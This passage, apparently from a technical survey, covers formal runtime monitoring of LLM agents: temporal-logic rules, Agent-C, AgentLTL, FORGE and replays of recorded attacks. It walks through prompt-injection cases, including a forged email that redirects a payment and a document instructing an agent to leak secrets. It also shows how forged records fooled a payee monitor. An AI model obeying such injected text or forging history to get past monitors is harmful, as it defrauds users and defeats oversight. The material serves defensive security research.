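A safety violation happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired later, whereas a liveness property never fails at a definite moment because the required event could still happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in "pay the invoice and never pay a stranger", the first requirement is a liveness property and the second is a safety property.

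Other requirements depend on how several runs compare. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) represents a system as the set of its possible traces and defines a *hyperproperty* as a set of permitted systems. One example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs do not affect what an outsider observes. Suppose the invoice agent learns that the user's balance is low and asks the supplier for two more weeks to pay. Whether this message leaks the balance depends on whether the agent would have sent it if the balance had been high, and the trace does not contain that other run.

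The requirements that matter for an agent fall into these categories as follows.

| Requirement | Kind | Does a finished trace settle it? | What a monitor can do during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drift | Safety, given a fixed test for drift | Yes | Block the first action that drifts |
| Finish the task | Liveness | Yes, because the run is over | Wait, since the agent may still finish |
| Finish within 20 calls | Safety | Yes | Detect the failure at the 20th call |
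| Do not leak | Hyperproperty | No | Enforce a stricter rule |

"Never drift" is a safety property only if the user must approve an action before the agent takes it. Under that rule, the second payment in the annual contract is a violation, and no later action can remove it from the trace. But if the user may approve a payment afterwards, a trace that violates the rule at step 5 can satisfy it at step 6, so the violation is no longer final. A monitor that blocks the payment may then block one the user would have approved.

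A deadline turns "finish the task" into a safety property because any failure then shows up in a finite trace. If an agent must make a payment within 20 calls, a trace of 20 calls without a payment violates the property, whatever the agent does next. If there is no limit, an agent that has made 500 calls without paying might still pay on the next one.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to violate a policy can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that depends on other runs. It cannot observe future steps, so it has to stop a run whose record is unacceptable even if the program was about to correct the problem. It can reject a run only after a finite number of steps.

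Schneider represents these monitors as automata. A rule against sending messages after reading a file needs two states, one for before the program has read a file and one for afterwards. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops a program that tries to send one. A monitor can use rules like this to prevent leaks. It cannot enforce noninterference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter safety property that rules leaks out, at the cost of blocking some harmless messages. (Taint tracking, which follows data from its source, is a finer approximation of non-leakage.)

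Enforcing a deadline does not ensure that the agent completes the task. A monitor can enforce the limit of 20 calls by stopping an unsuccessful agent after 19. The trace then contains no violation, but the invoice is still unpaid. A monitor cannot enforce a limit in seconds even this way because, as Schneider points out, time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program.

A monitor can enforce more properties if it can also suppress actions and insert them later. Ligatti and colleagues call such a monitor an *edit automaton* and show that it can enforce every reasonable safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. For example, it can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment by withholding each payment until the program issues the confirmation, and then releasing both.

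Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate in front of an agent's tool calls cannot enforce a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation. The gate has to allow, block or replace each call when the agent proposes it. If it allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, it cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that might have complied. Ray shows that such a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permitted prefixes it can recognise, apart from the property that permits nothing. A bank that holds payments until evening restores some of an edit automaton's ability to withhold actions and release them later, but only if the agent can continue without the result of the payment.

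### Does the halting problem rule out verification?

Some papers on agent security argue from undecidability that permission systems cannot control agents. In a detailed version of the argument, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of trust and authorization in agents, imagine an agent instructed to simulate a machine M and to execute the command `DELETE_ROOT` if and only if M halts. No verifier can predict, for every M, whether the agent will execute the command. Whether an arbitrary agent will stay within its permissions is therefore undecidable, and they conclude that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents.

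The theorem holds for agents with unlimited time and memory, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose a monitor between the agent and its tools refuses every `DELETE_ROOT` call. The command then never runs, whether or not M halts, and one can prove this by reading the monitor's code, without predicting whether the agent will attempt the command, which nobody can do. The proof is meant to show that fixed lists of permissions fail, but such a list is enough to stop the agent it describes.

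Shi and colleagues extend the argument to checks that take context into account. A command that lists files may prepare for a later one that deletes them, and they argue that recognising the danger would require predicting the rest of the run. But a monitor enforcing a safety property does not need to predict anything, because it can allow the listing and block the deletion. If the harm lies in a combination of steps, such as an annual fee paid in instalments, the monitor can keep a running total.

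Some researchers also apply Rice's theorem to prompt injection, arguing that whether an input makes an agent deviate from its intended behaviour is a property of the program's behaviour. But the theorem concerns arbitrary programs with no limit on running time. A particular model with a limited context and a limited number of calls is a finite system, so one could in principle run it on an email for every possible outcome of its random sampling. This would take an infeasible amount of computation and would still require a definition of "intended behaviour". Großmann (2026) doubts that general guarantees are possible, but notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that such hardness results describe the worst case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

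Shi and colleagues' better argument against fixed permissions is that the same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or extract password reset links. This argument does not depend on the halting problem, and it is a good reason to write more precise rules.

Undecidability matters again when an action is itself a program. If the agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code, the monitor has to judge a whole script from a single call, which is the gatekeeper's problem. One solution is to monitor the script's operations as it runs, so that a payment made inside the script goes through the same check as any other payment. More generally, Schneider requires that every relevant action reaches the monitor and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. For example, a rule about `send_money` is not enough if the agent can also pay through the bank's website.

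Whether a rule is trivial can also be undecidable, even when a monitor can enforce the rule one step at a time. Ray shows that no algorithm can decide this in general for rules that may use two counters that go down as well as up. Ray also identifies a restricted class of rules, including spending caps, whose counters only go up and for which the question is decidable.

### Checking the wrong rule

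A monitor that enforces a rule perfectly can still fail the user, because the enforcement theorems take the rule's predicates as given. Ray illustrates this with two safety properties for an assistant that handles email and payments. One caps how much the assistant may send each recipient per day, which a program can check by adding up the payments. The other forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A program can look up the recipient, but a fallible judge has to decide whether the text contains personal information. As with the oracle functions of Siu and colleagues, the guarantee depends on the judge's answers being correct.

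Replacing the judge with a lookup removes this source of error, but the problem remains, as it did with the rule about known accounts.

Decidability applies only to well-defined questions, and "is this what the user meant?" is not well defined until someone specifies what the user meant. No theorem therefore shows that a user's intent is undecidable. In Pérez-Acle's setting, the gatekeeper has the rule and access to the program, but no way to compute the answer. A verifier that lacks information about what the user wants cannot get it through more computation, though it might by asking the user.

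Even the user may not have a single answer about what they intended. Großmann points out that an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. The annual contract goes beyond the user's instruction, but it might serve the broader goal of keeping the supplier at a good price. The user will probably say they never wanted the contract if the supplier goes bankrupt in March, but they may be glad to have it if prices double. Großmann argues that one has to fix the target before the outcome is known, because otherwise almost any bad result can count as misalignment.

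Because verification needs a fixed target, people may choose rules that are easy to check over rules that capture what the user wants. Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements so that a visible action shows compliance, for example by requiring a program to publish a signed attestation before it acts. A requirement that the user approve a payment has this form. A trace can show whether the user approved it, but not whether they read the request first.

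Schneider describes the usual way to find such faults, which is to work out what the formal rule implies and compare that with the informal requirement. One can work out the implications by proof, by testing the rule on scenarios or by building a prototype. Testing the known-account rule on the new supplier reveals the fault immediately, but only if someone thinks to test that case.

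## Checking tool calls against temporal rules

Under the rule about known accounts, the agent may pay an account only after that account has appeared in the transaction list. Temporal logic can express such rules about the order of events, and general-purpose software can check a trace against them.

### Temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is the version of temporal logic that applies to runs that end. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use four temporal operators, each evaluated at a particular action in the trace:

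- X φ (next): there is a next action, and φ is true there.
- F φ (eventually): φ is true now or at some later action.
- G φ (always): φ is true now and at every later action.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every action before that.

For example, G(pay → F confirm) requires a confirmation after every payment. A finished trace either satisfies or violates this formula. During a run, a formula can be permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied for now or violated for now. This one is violated for now whenever a payment has not yet been confirmed, and a monitor can give a final verdict only when the run ends.

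LTLf works with a fixed list of yes-or-no propositions, such as "the agent calls `send_money`". It has no variables, so a developer who wanted the paid account to match one in the transaction list would need a separate formula for every account number. *Metric first-order temporal logic* (MFOTL) adds variables that range over data, along with time limits. It also has operators that look back. ONCE φ means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier point. The known-account rule becomes

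G ∀p (transfer(p) → ONCE known_payee(p))

where known_payee(p) marks the moment when account p appears in the user's account data.

A time limit goes in brackets, so ONCE[0,24] consent(o) is true only if someone consented to o within the last 24 hours. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule like this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using logs they had written themselves. A data export 12 hours after consent satisfied the rule, and the same export 48 hours after consent violated it.

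### Running the rule by hand

To check the known-account rule, a monitor only has to keep a set K of the accounts that have appeared in account data so far. In the honest run, K starts empty. `read_inbox` adds nothing to it, because the text of an email is not account data. `get_transactions` returns the earlier payments to the account ending in 4417, so K becomes {4417}. The agent then proposes to pay 4417, and the monitor allows the call because 4417 is in K.

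The table shows what happens in other versions of the story. In the last one, the agent misreads the invoice and adds a zero.

| Case | Proposed payment | K at that point | Monitor | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payment | 1,200 to the attacker's account | {4417} | Blocks | Block |
| New supplier | 1,200 to the supplier's account | Empty | Blocks | Pay |
| Wrong amount | 12,000 to 4417 | {4417} | Passes | Block |

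Neither the attacker's account nor the new supplier's is added to K, because both appear only in emails. The monitor allows the wrong amount because the formula has no condition on amounts.

A developer could add a rule about amounts:

G ∀p ∀m (transfer(p, m) → ONCE invoice(p, m))

This rule requires an earlier invoice with the same payee and amount, so it stops the payment of 12,000. But a program has to extract the invoice events from emails, and a forged email can also contain an invoice. Enforcing both rules would stop the attacker and the payment of the wrong amount, but it would still block the new supplier.

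The verdict also depends on which lookups the agent has made. If it skips `get_transactions`, K stays empty and the monitor blocks even the legitimate payment. If a payment to an attacker goes through by another route, the next lookup returns the attacker's account as a past payee, so the monitor allows every later payment to that account.

### Enforcing rules while an agent works

AgentSpec, a system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, lets developers write rules made up of a triggering event, predicates over the current execution context, and an enforcement action. For the invoice agent, a proposed call to `send_money` would trigger the rule, the predicate would test whether the account is missing from the list, and the enforcement action would reject the call. Kekatos and colleagues note that AgentSpec has a formal semantics and supports some rules about earlier events. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints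 for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the state of the tools, such as the payment method that a shop's database records for an order.

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which can query that state through functions that the tools' developers provide. Its central construct is Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂). If Tₜ is the tool that the agent calls at step t, this means

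∀t (Tₜ = P ∧ φ₁ → ∃t′ < t (Tₜ′ = P′ ∧ φ₂))

For example, P might open a customer's order, and P′ might look up a customer by email. The condition φ₂ then requires the lookup to have succeeded and returned the customer who owns the order. If the rule required only some earlier lookup, one customer could read another's order.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula, and passes the formula to Z3, a program that searches for values that make such formulas true. If the trace has some continuation that satisfies the rules, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, or if Z3 cannot decide, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the point where the model chose the tool. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this needs, so with their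 models Agent-C has to prompt again from the start.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a call, the trace extended with that call also complies. A trace complies if some continuation of it would satisfy the rules, even if the agent does not follow that continuation. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. Their theorem about whole runs covers only runs that end without such an error. They also assume that no other process changes the tools' state.

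Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C with live agents on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, plus 34 adversarial tasks of their own. For open-weight models, conformance to the policies averaged 37.79% without a guardrail, 73.8% with DynaGuard (which uses a language model as a judge), 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. They wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so the AgentSpec figure is a competitor's measurement. Among commercial models, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

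Perfect conformance is expected given the proof, so the effect on the agents' work is more informative. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. At least on these tasks, blocking tool calls did not stop the agents from finishing their work. An agent that receives an error message can often find a permitted way to continue.

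The proof does not cover the translation of the policy into rules. One tau-bench policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The Agent-C version accepts a payment method if it matches the order or if its identifier contains "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the text match does not establish that the gift card exists or belongs to the customer. A refund to someone else's gift card would satisfy the rule and go through unless the refund tool itself checks who owns the card.

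### Scoring a trace instead of passing or failing it

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, also derive their rule language from first-order temporal logic, but they use it to measure how closely an agent follows a procedure. Each rule κᵢ has a weight wᵢ. If V is the set of rules that the trace violates, the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the rules in V) / (total weight of all the rules)

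The same rules can block calls during a run, except for those that only the end of the run can settle.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on synthetic procedures with loops, branches and a required order of calls. In the setting they call block-and-warn, the harness blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. This raised compliance for five models, for example from 0.789 to 0.961 for Gemma-4-31B, and slightly lowered it for the other two, which already scored well. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule. It gave the lowest score of any setting for three models (four according to the paper's text), because an agent whose run has ended cannot correct its mistake. Block-and-warn worked better in these tests, but it cannot guarantee compliance because an agent can override it by repeating the call.

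A high compliance score does not imply a correct answer. Qwen3-Next-80B had higher compliance than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.874 versus 0.735) but answered fewer tasks correctly (43.3% versus 94.4%). The score is still useful in training. When Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that gave compliance half the weight, its compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its accuracy from 13.4% to 57.2%. The tools did only simple arithmetic, so these gains may not carry over to tools that handle email or banking.

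A trace can also satisfy a rule trivially. In a separate experiment with questions about code, one rule required every name or number in the agent's answer to appear in some tool's output, so an answer with no names or numbers satisfied it automatically. When the prompt told the larger models to answer only from evidence, they satisfied the rule more often, mostly by refusing to answer.

### A specification for every case

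General rules leave out the details of a particular task, such as the right amount. SafeActBench, a benchmark that Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, introduce, has a separate specification for each of its 656 cases. For every consequential action a, the specification lists the facts R(a) that the agent has to establish first:

Supported(a) ⟺ every fact r in R(a) is established before a

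The specification also defines the correct tool, target and arguments, and any results that later actions must use. A deterministic program compares the trace with the specification, without an LLM judge. In the 86 simplest cases, the agent only judges a proposed action, and the program scores that judgment.

Suppose an agent has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. It looks up another charge, C1, finds the expected amount, and refunds C2. If the refund is correct, a benchmark that compares final database states would accept it. SafeActBench rejects it because looking up C1 does not verify anything about C2. Its evaluator can also detect when an agent is right not to act but never made the checks that would justify that decision.

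A similar specification for the invoice task could require exactly one payment of 1,200 euros to the account on the genuine invoice. It would allow the new supplier and reject the wrong amount, the redirected payment and the annual contract. But whoever writes it has to know the right answer, and the user of a live agent usually doesn't.

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses. The most successful combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, met the whole specification in 67.2% of cases, and the least successful, GLM-5.2 in ZCode, in 37.7%. In cases that called for a single action, 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which the agent acted included an action taken before the evidence was complete. When agents acted after the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93.2% of the time. A temporal rule could therefore, in principle, catch most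 of the mistakes.

Such a rule would have to check what a lookup returned, not just whether the agent made the call. In 43 of the cases, Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable. The three combinations they tested still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. Of the 66 runs with an action, 65 included a call to the tool that should have returned the record. A rule requiring only an earlier call to that tool could pass a run in which the call didn't return the record.

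### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well general rules work without a specification for each case. They took traces recorded by other researchers, converted them into lists of events, and checked them with MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL. No agent ran during the study, so the results show how often a rule would have raised an alarm but not how an agent would have reacted to a blocked call.

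They wrote five rules, each requiring earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, committing money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. A program recognises these actions by words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the names of the tools. For money, a violation has the form

financial(a) ∧ ¬ONCE approved(a)

The traces came from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. STAC contains 483 attacks in which calls that look harmless one at a time lead to a harmful final step. R-Judge contains 571 records of agent runs, 301 of which people labelled unsafe. The AgentDojo figures are for runs with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without any defense.

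| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Kekatos and colleagues call the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm the *benign firing rate*. Its 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%, based on only 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. They consider the rate too high for the rules to block calls automatically and suggest using them to select runs for human review.

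The formal part of the study is solid. Three other monitors, including VeriMon, whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks as MonPoly. But all four relied on the same program to turn tool calls into events, and a proof about the monitor can't reveal errors in that program. On AgentDojo, an early version of it treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", in a tool name as a sign of approval. It found those letters in `invite_user_to_slack` and counted each such call as an approval, which prevented every later rule in the run from triggering. Correcting this and a related error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

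The low rate on R-Judge, by contrast, arises because much of the harm there lies in the meaning of a text, such as unsafe advice or misinformation, which the names and order of the calls don't reveal. Kekatos and colleagues interpret the result as a limit of any check of a trace's structure. However, Xiao and colleagues detected 87.0% of the unsafe records with temporal rules, and 97.0% of their alarms were correct. They derived their rules from R-Judge's own list of risks and used predicates that can search for patterns in text. The 23.6% rate therefore reflects the limits of the five general rules more than those of temporal logic itself, though rules fitted to one benchmark's risks may do worse elsewhere.

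### Missing approvals and timestamps

The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals at all, so ONCE approved(a) is always false and its negation always true. The condition for a violation then reduces from

financial(a) ∧ ¬ONCE approved(a)

to financial(a) alone. The rule flags every action of the given type, and as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge, a list of keywords would do the same.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Many of the attacked runs would probably have raised an alarm without the attack, because the user's own request also involved a payment. Across all the AgentDojo tasks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks. Some of these alarms may have concerned an earlier, legitimate step, though Kekatos and colleagues count them all as chances to prevent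 the harm.

Better extraction of approvals would not help, because in AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and so cannot respond to a proposed action. STAC allows several messages, but only 3 of its 483 attacks contain language granting permission before the harmful step. Even a recorded approval may not come from a person. In one STAC attack, the agent calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`, and the agent's own call satisfies the rule's approval requirement.

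Tau-bench differs because its policies require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues found an average of 7.08 user messages per run, and in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%) the user granted permission before a change. A rule could therefore distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones. But tau-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot measure how many such a rule would detect.

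The three attack collections record the order of events but not their times, so rules with time limits, such as the one about consent in the last 24 hours, remain untested on recorded attacks.

### Rules about the payee

The traces do contain account numbers, so Kekatos and colleagues could test the known-account rule. They used GPT-4o's banking runs to compare it with a rule that flags every transfer. They made the same comparison for email, where the narrower rule flags only recipients who have not appeared in the user's contacts or calendar. Each row below gives the rates for one rule.

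| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Any outgoing message or file | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payee rule nearly halved the alarms on harmless runs but lost about an eighth of the detections. There were few harmless runs, but the effect also appears with other models. Across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the payee rule removed alarms from 75 of 700 harmless banking runs, and the recipient rule removed them from 37 of 1,376 harmless office runs.

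Replacing the two broad rules with the narrower ones helps less when all five rules are in force. It reduced the share of harmless banking and office runs that raised at least one alarm from 40.8% to 32.4%, while detection fell from 80.6% to 79.6%. A run that no longer violates the payee rule often still violates another, for example by changing a setting.

Xiao and colleagues had far fewer false alarms in their own replay of AgentDojo. Their rule blocks an action if its target came from a tool's output and is not on a list of legitimate targets for the task. With GPT-4o, the rule reduced the share of runs in which attacks succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. With such a list, a monitor could allow the new supplier and block the attacker. But the list came partly from the benchmark's reference solution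 for each task, and tasks outside a benchmark have no reference solution.

### Forged history

A rule about known payees depends on the trace, and an attacker can write into parts of the trace. In the first version that Kekatos and colleagues tested, an account counted as known if it appeared in the format of a structured record. They inserted forged records into runs that the rules had flagged and rechecked them. The verdict changed to "known" in 94.0% of 403 banking runs and 99.0% of 203 office runs. The agent's recorded actions stayed the same, so the forgery affected only the monitor.

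The corrected version ties each record to the lookup that produced it, so an account counts as known only if it appears in the response to a lookup that the agent made. For the invoice agent, an account in the response to `get_transactions` would count, but one in a message that imitates such a response would not. With this change, none of the tested forgeries succeeded. Detection and the number of false alarms stayed the same, so an evaluation without an attacker could not have distinguished the secure version from the insecure one.

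Kekatos and colleagues note that the protection fails if an attacker can also forge the lookup or compromise the tool that answers it. The rule also accepts any payee that appears in the genuine account data, so an attacker who can get an entry into that data will pass the check.

They propose further conditions that would address some of the cases in the invoice example. An approval should apply to an exact payee and amount, which would catch the extra zero if the user had approved the right figure. A new payee should require explicit confirmation, which would let the user pay the new supplier. A trusted contact should predate the current session, so that an account cannot become trusted during an attack.

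Kekatos and colleagues could not test these conditions because the recorded traces lack the necessary information. They recommend recording twelve fields for every event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, the state before and after, and a trust domain, which indicates how far to trust the event's origin. They argue that the harness has all of this information when the agent calls a tool. However, the approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything. The source field is also harder to fill in than a timestamp because the harness cannot determine which text led the model to choose a particular tool argument.

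## Tracking where data and instructions came from

*Taint tracking* attaches a label such as "untrusted" to a piece of data and copies the label to everything computed from that data. The harness cannot determine which text led the model to make a particular tool call, but it can record which text the model had read by then. A monitor that tracks taint therefore treats all of that text as a possible cause of the call.

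### Recording what an action may depend on

*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) describes an early runtime monitor that enforced a developer's rules without trying to detect prompt injections. FORGE takes the same approach, but its rules can also refer to the chain of events that led to an action (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026).

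FORGE treats every message, tool call and tool result as an *event*. Events that have outside effects or are security-sensitive, such as sending an email, are *actions*. FORGE intercepts each action before it takes effect.

The events are ordered by a *happens-before* relation, an idea that Leslie Lamport introduced for distributed computer systems. Writing u ≺ v means that event u came before event v and may have influenced it. This is the case if

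- the same agent, user or tool produced u and then v,
- whoever produced v had already received the message u, or
- u is a tool call and v is its result.

The relation also follows chains, so if u ≺ v and v ≺ w, then u ≺ w.

With a single agent, this order is nearly the same as the order of the trace, but the difference matters when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads a stranger's document while another sends an email, and no message has passed between them. A log might list the read first, but the graph contains no path from the document to the email, so FORGE does not treat the email as influenced by the document.

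### From facts to a verdict

Developers write FORGE's rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. Palumbo and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to summarize a vendor's document and email the summary to the user. The document contains an injected instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent reads the document (event v3), then reads a confidential file (v5), and then tries to email an outside address (v6). At that point FORGE has these facts:

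```
ExternalSend(v6).
UntrustedInput(v3).
SensitiveInput(v5).
DependsOn(v6, v3).
DependsOn(v6, v5).
```

The policy consists of five rules, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
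```

The first rule marks v3 as tainted. Since v6 depends on v3, the second rule marks v6 as tainted too. The next two rules mark v5 and then v6 as carrying a secret. All three conditions of the last rule hold for v6, so FORGE derives `Deny(v6)` and blocks the email. The second and fourth rules are recursive, so FORGE would still block the email if ten messages lay between it and the document.

A policy can also contain rules that derive `Allow`. If FORGE derives both verdicts for an action, the denial takes precedence. If it derives neither, the developer's default applies. Evaluation always ends with a single result because the set of facts is finite.

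Palumbo and colleagues tested this policy on a GPT-4.1-mini agent by injecting an instruction to send top-secret files to an outsider. The agent sent the files in all five trials when its only defense was a prompt telling it not to leak data, and in none when the policy was enforced. It also completed a harmless version of the task in all five trials, but that email went to a colleague, so the rule about external recipients did not apply.

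### The same rule on the invoice agent

In the redirected payment, the result of `read_inbox` is untrusted because strangers can write to the inbox, and the result of `get_transactions` is confidential. The proposed payment depends on both because the agent read both before proposing it. A payment can carry a message to the payee, so the developer can reasonably count payments as external sends. If they do, FORGE derives a denial and blocks the payment.

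The rule also blocks payment of the honest invoice by the same derivation, because the agent again reads the inbox and the transaction history before paying someone outside. It blocks the payments to the new supplier and for the annual contract too. Skipping `get_transactions` would not help if the developer also labels the inbox as confidential.

FORGE records each message from the model as depending on every message in the history that the model received, because any of them could have affected it. An unnecessary dependency makes the monitor stricter, whereas a missing one could let an attack through. But this approach causes *over-tainting*. Once a model has read untrusted text, everything it writes may depend on that text, so every later action is tainted, even a payment to an account number that the user typed into the request.

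Exact instruction attribution, the function I in the framework of Siu and colleagues, would solve much of this problem. It would show that the forged email led to the redirected payment and that an unrelated newsletter in the same inbox had no effect. Exact attribution remains unsolved, so a monitor must rely on either a safe overestimate or an uncertain guess.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model regenerate the response from those messages alone. If all of them are trusted, the new response can carry a more permissive label. However, untrusted text may influence which messages are selected. The paper also describes a system that estimates the dependencies from the model's attention patterns or by asking a second LLM, so the monitor again depends on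 a learned judgement.

Even perfect attribution would not show that an action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The forged email likewise causes a payment without justifying it, whereas the honest invoice does both.

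### What FORGE guarantees

If FORGE's policy derives a denial for an action, the action never executes. Palumbo and colleagues present this as following from the system's construction, under two conditions:

- *Complete mediation*: FORGE intercepts every action the policy covers before the action takes effect.
- *Faithful observation*: the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved.

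The first condition fails if the agent's code opens a raw network connection that FORGE does not monitor. The second fails if provenance is forged, or if a tool starts several tasks in parallel and FORGE evaluates an action before recording their messages. The survey by Wang and colleagues found that few systems report protecting their traces against tampering.

Protecting the user requires a third assumption, that the policy expresses what the user intended. Palumbo and colleagues state it openly, adding that an unsafe action the policy permits falls outside the guarantee. (FORGE can have an LLM translate written instructions into Datalog, but without any guarantee that the translation is correct.)

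This defense requires no assumptions about the model. Even if the model misreads the task or obeys the attacker, the blocked email is not sent. This is an advantage over a defense that works only if the model recognizes the attack.

### Checking arguments instead of the whole context

To reduce over-tainting, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a second policy that checks the arguments of a call. A tainted action may go ahead if its destination comes from the user's request, a record kept by the system's operator or another trusted source. The user must also have asked for that kind of effect, such as a deletion, and for most effects the policy checks the particular target. Only the original request counts as evidence of what the user wants, so text in an email cannot serve as permission.

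Users do not always name the target in their request. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name appears only in a tool's output, next to the names of the other files. Provenance cannot distinguish these names because they have the same source. FORGE therefore identifies the largest file from the list and compares it with the agent's choice. A further rule stops the agent from deleting one file, fetching the list again and deleting what is now the largest.

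Palumbo and colleagues tested both kinds of policy on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, running 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks five times each. In the results below, the harness also repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results, which makes the model less likely to follow an injection. The tool filter has an LLM choose which tools to permit, based on the request, before the run. The whole-context policy comes from FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, and blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text.

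| Added defense | Attacks scored as successful | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Mean runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.40 s |
| FORGE, whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE, arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

Checking arguments let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as checking the whole context did, with almost the same security. It still lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by 21 percentage points. The tool filter lowered it by about half as much but let through more than three times as many attacks. Which is better depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

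The argument policy blocked at least one action in 151 of the 485 harmless runs (31%), and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those. The whole-context policy blocked at least one action in 287 harmless runs, and the agent completed the task in 10 of those. Some of these blocks may have been correct, but an agent on AgentDojo can't always find another permitted way to complete its task.

Most of the attacks still counted as successful did no damage. AgentDojo counts one attack on the messaging service Slack as successful if the agent attempts certain calls, even when FORGE blocks them all. Without these cases, the success rate under the argument policy falls to 0.2%. The other successful attacks got the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its closing message, which FORGE does not check.

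In their summary, Palumbo and colleagues give the median increase in runtime for the argument policy, which is 6%. The mean increase was 30%, partly because a blocked agent has to call the model again. The check itself took a median of less than a millisecond per decision on τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, with 32 agents running at once.

FORGE also improved results on τ²-bench, where an agent that breaks the company's policy often also fails the task. The average success rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. However, the benchmark misses some violations. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials received full marks.

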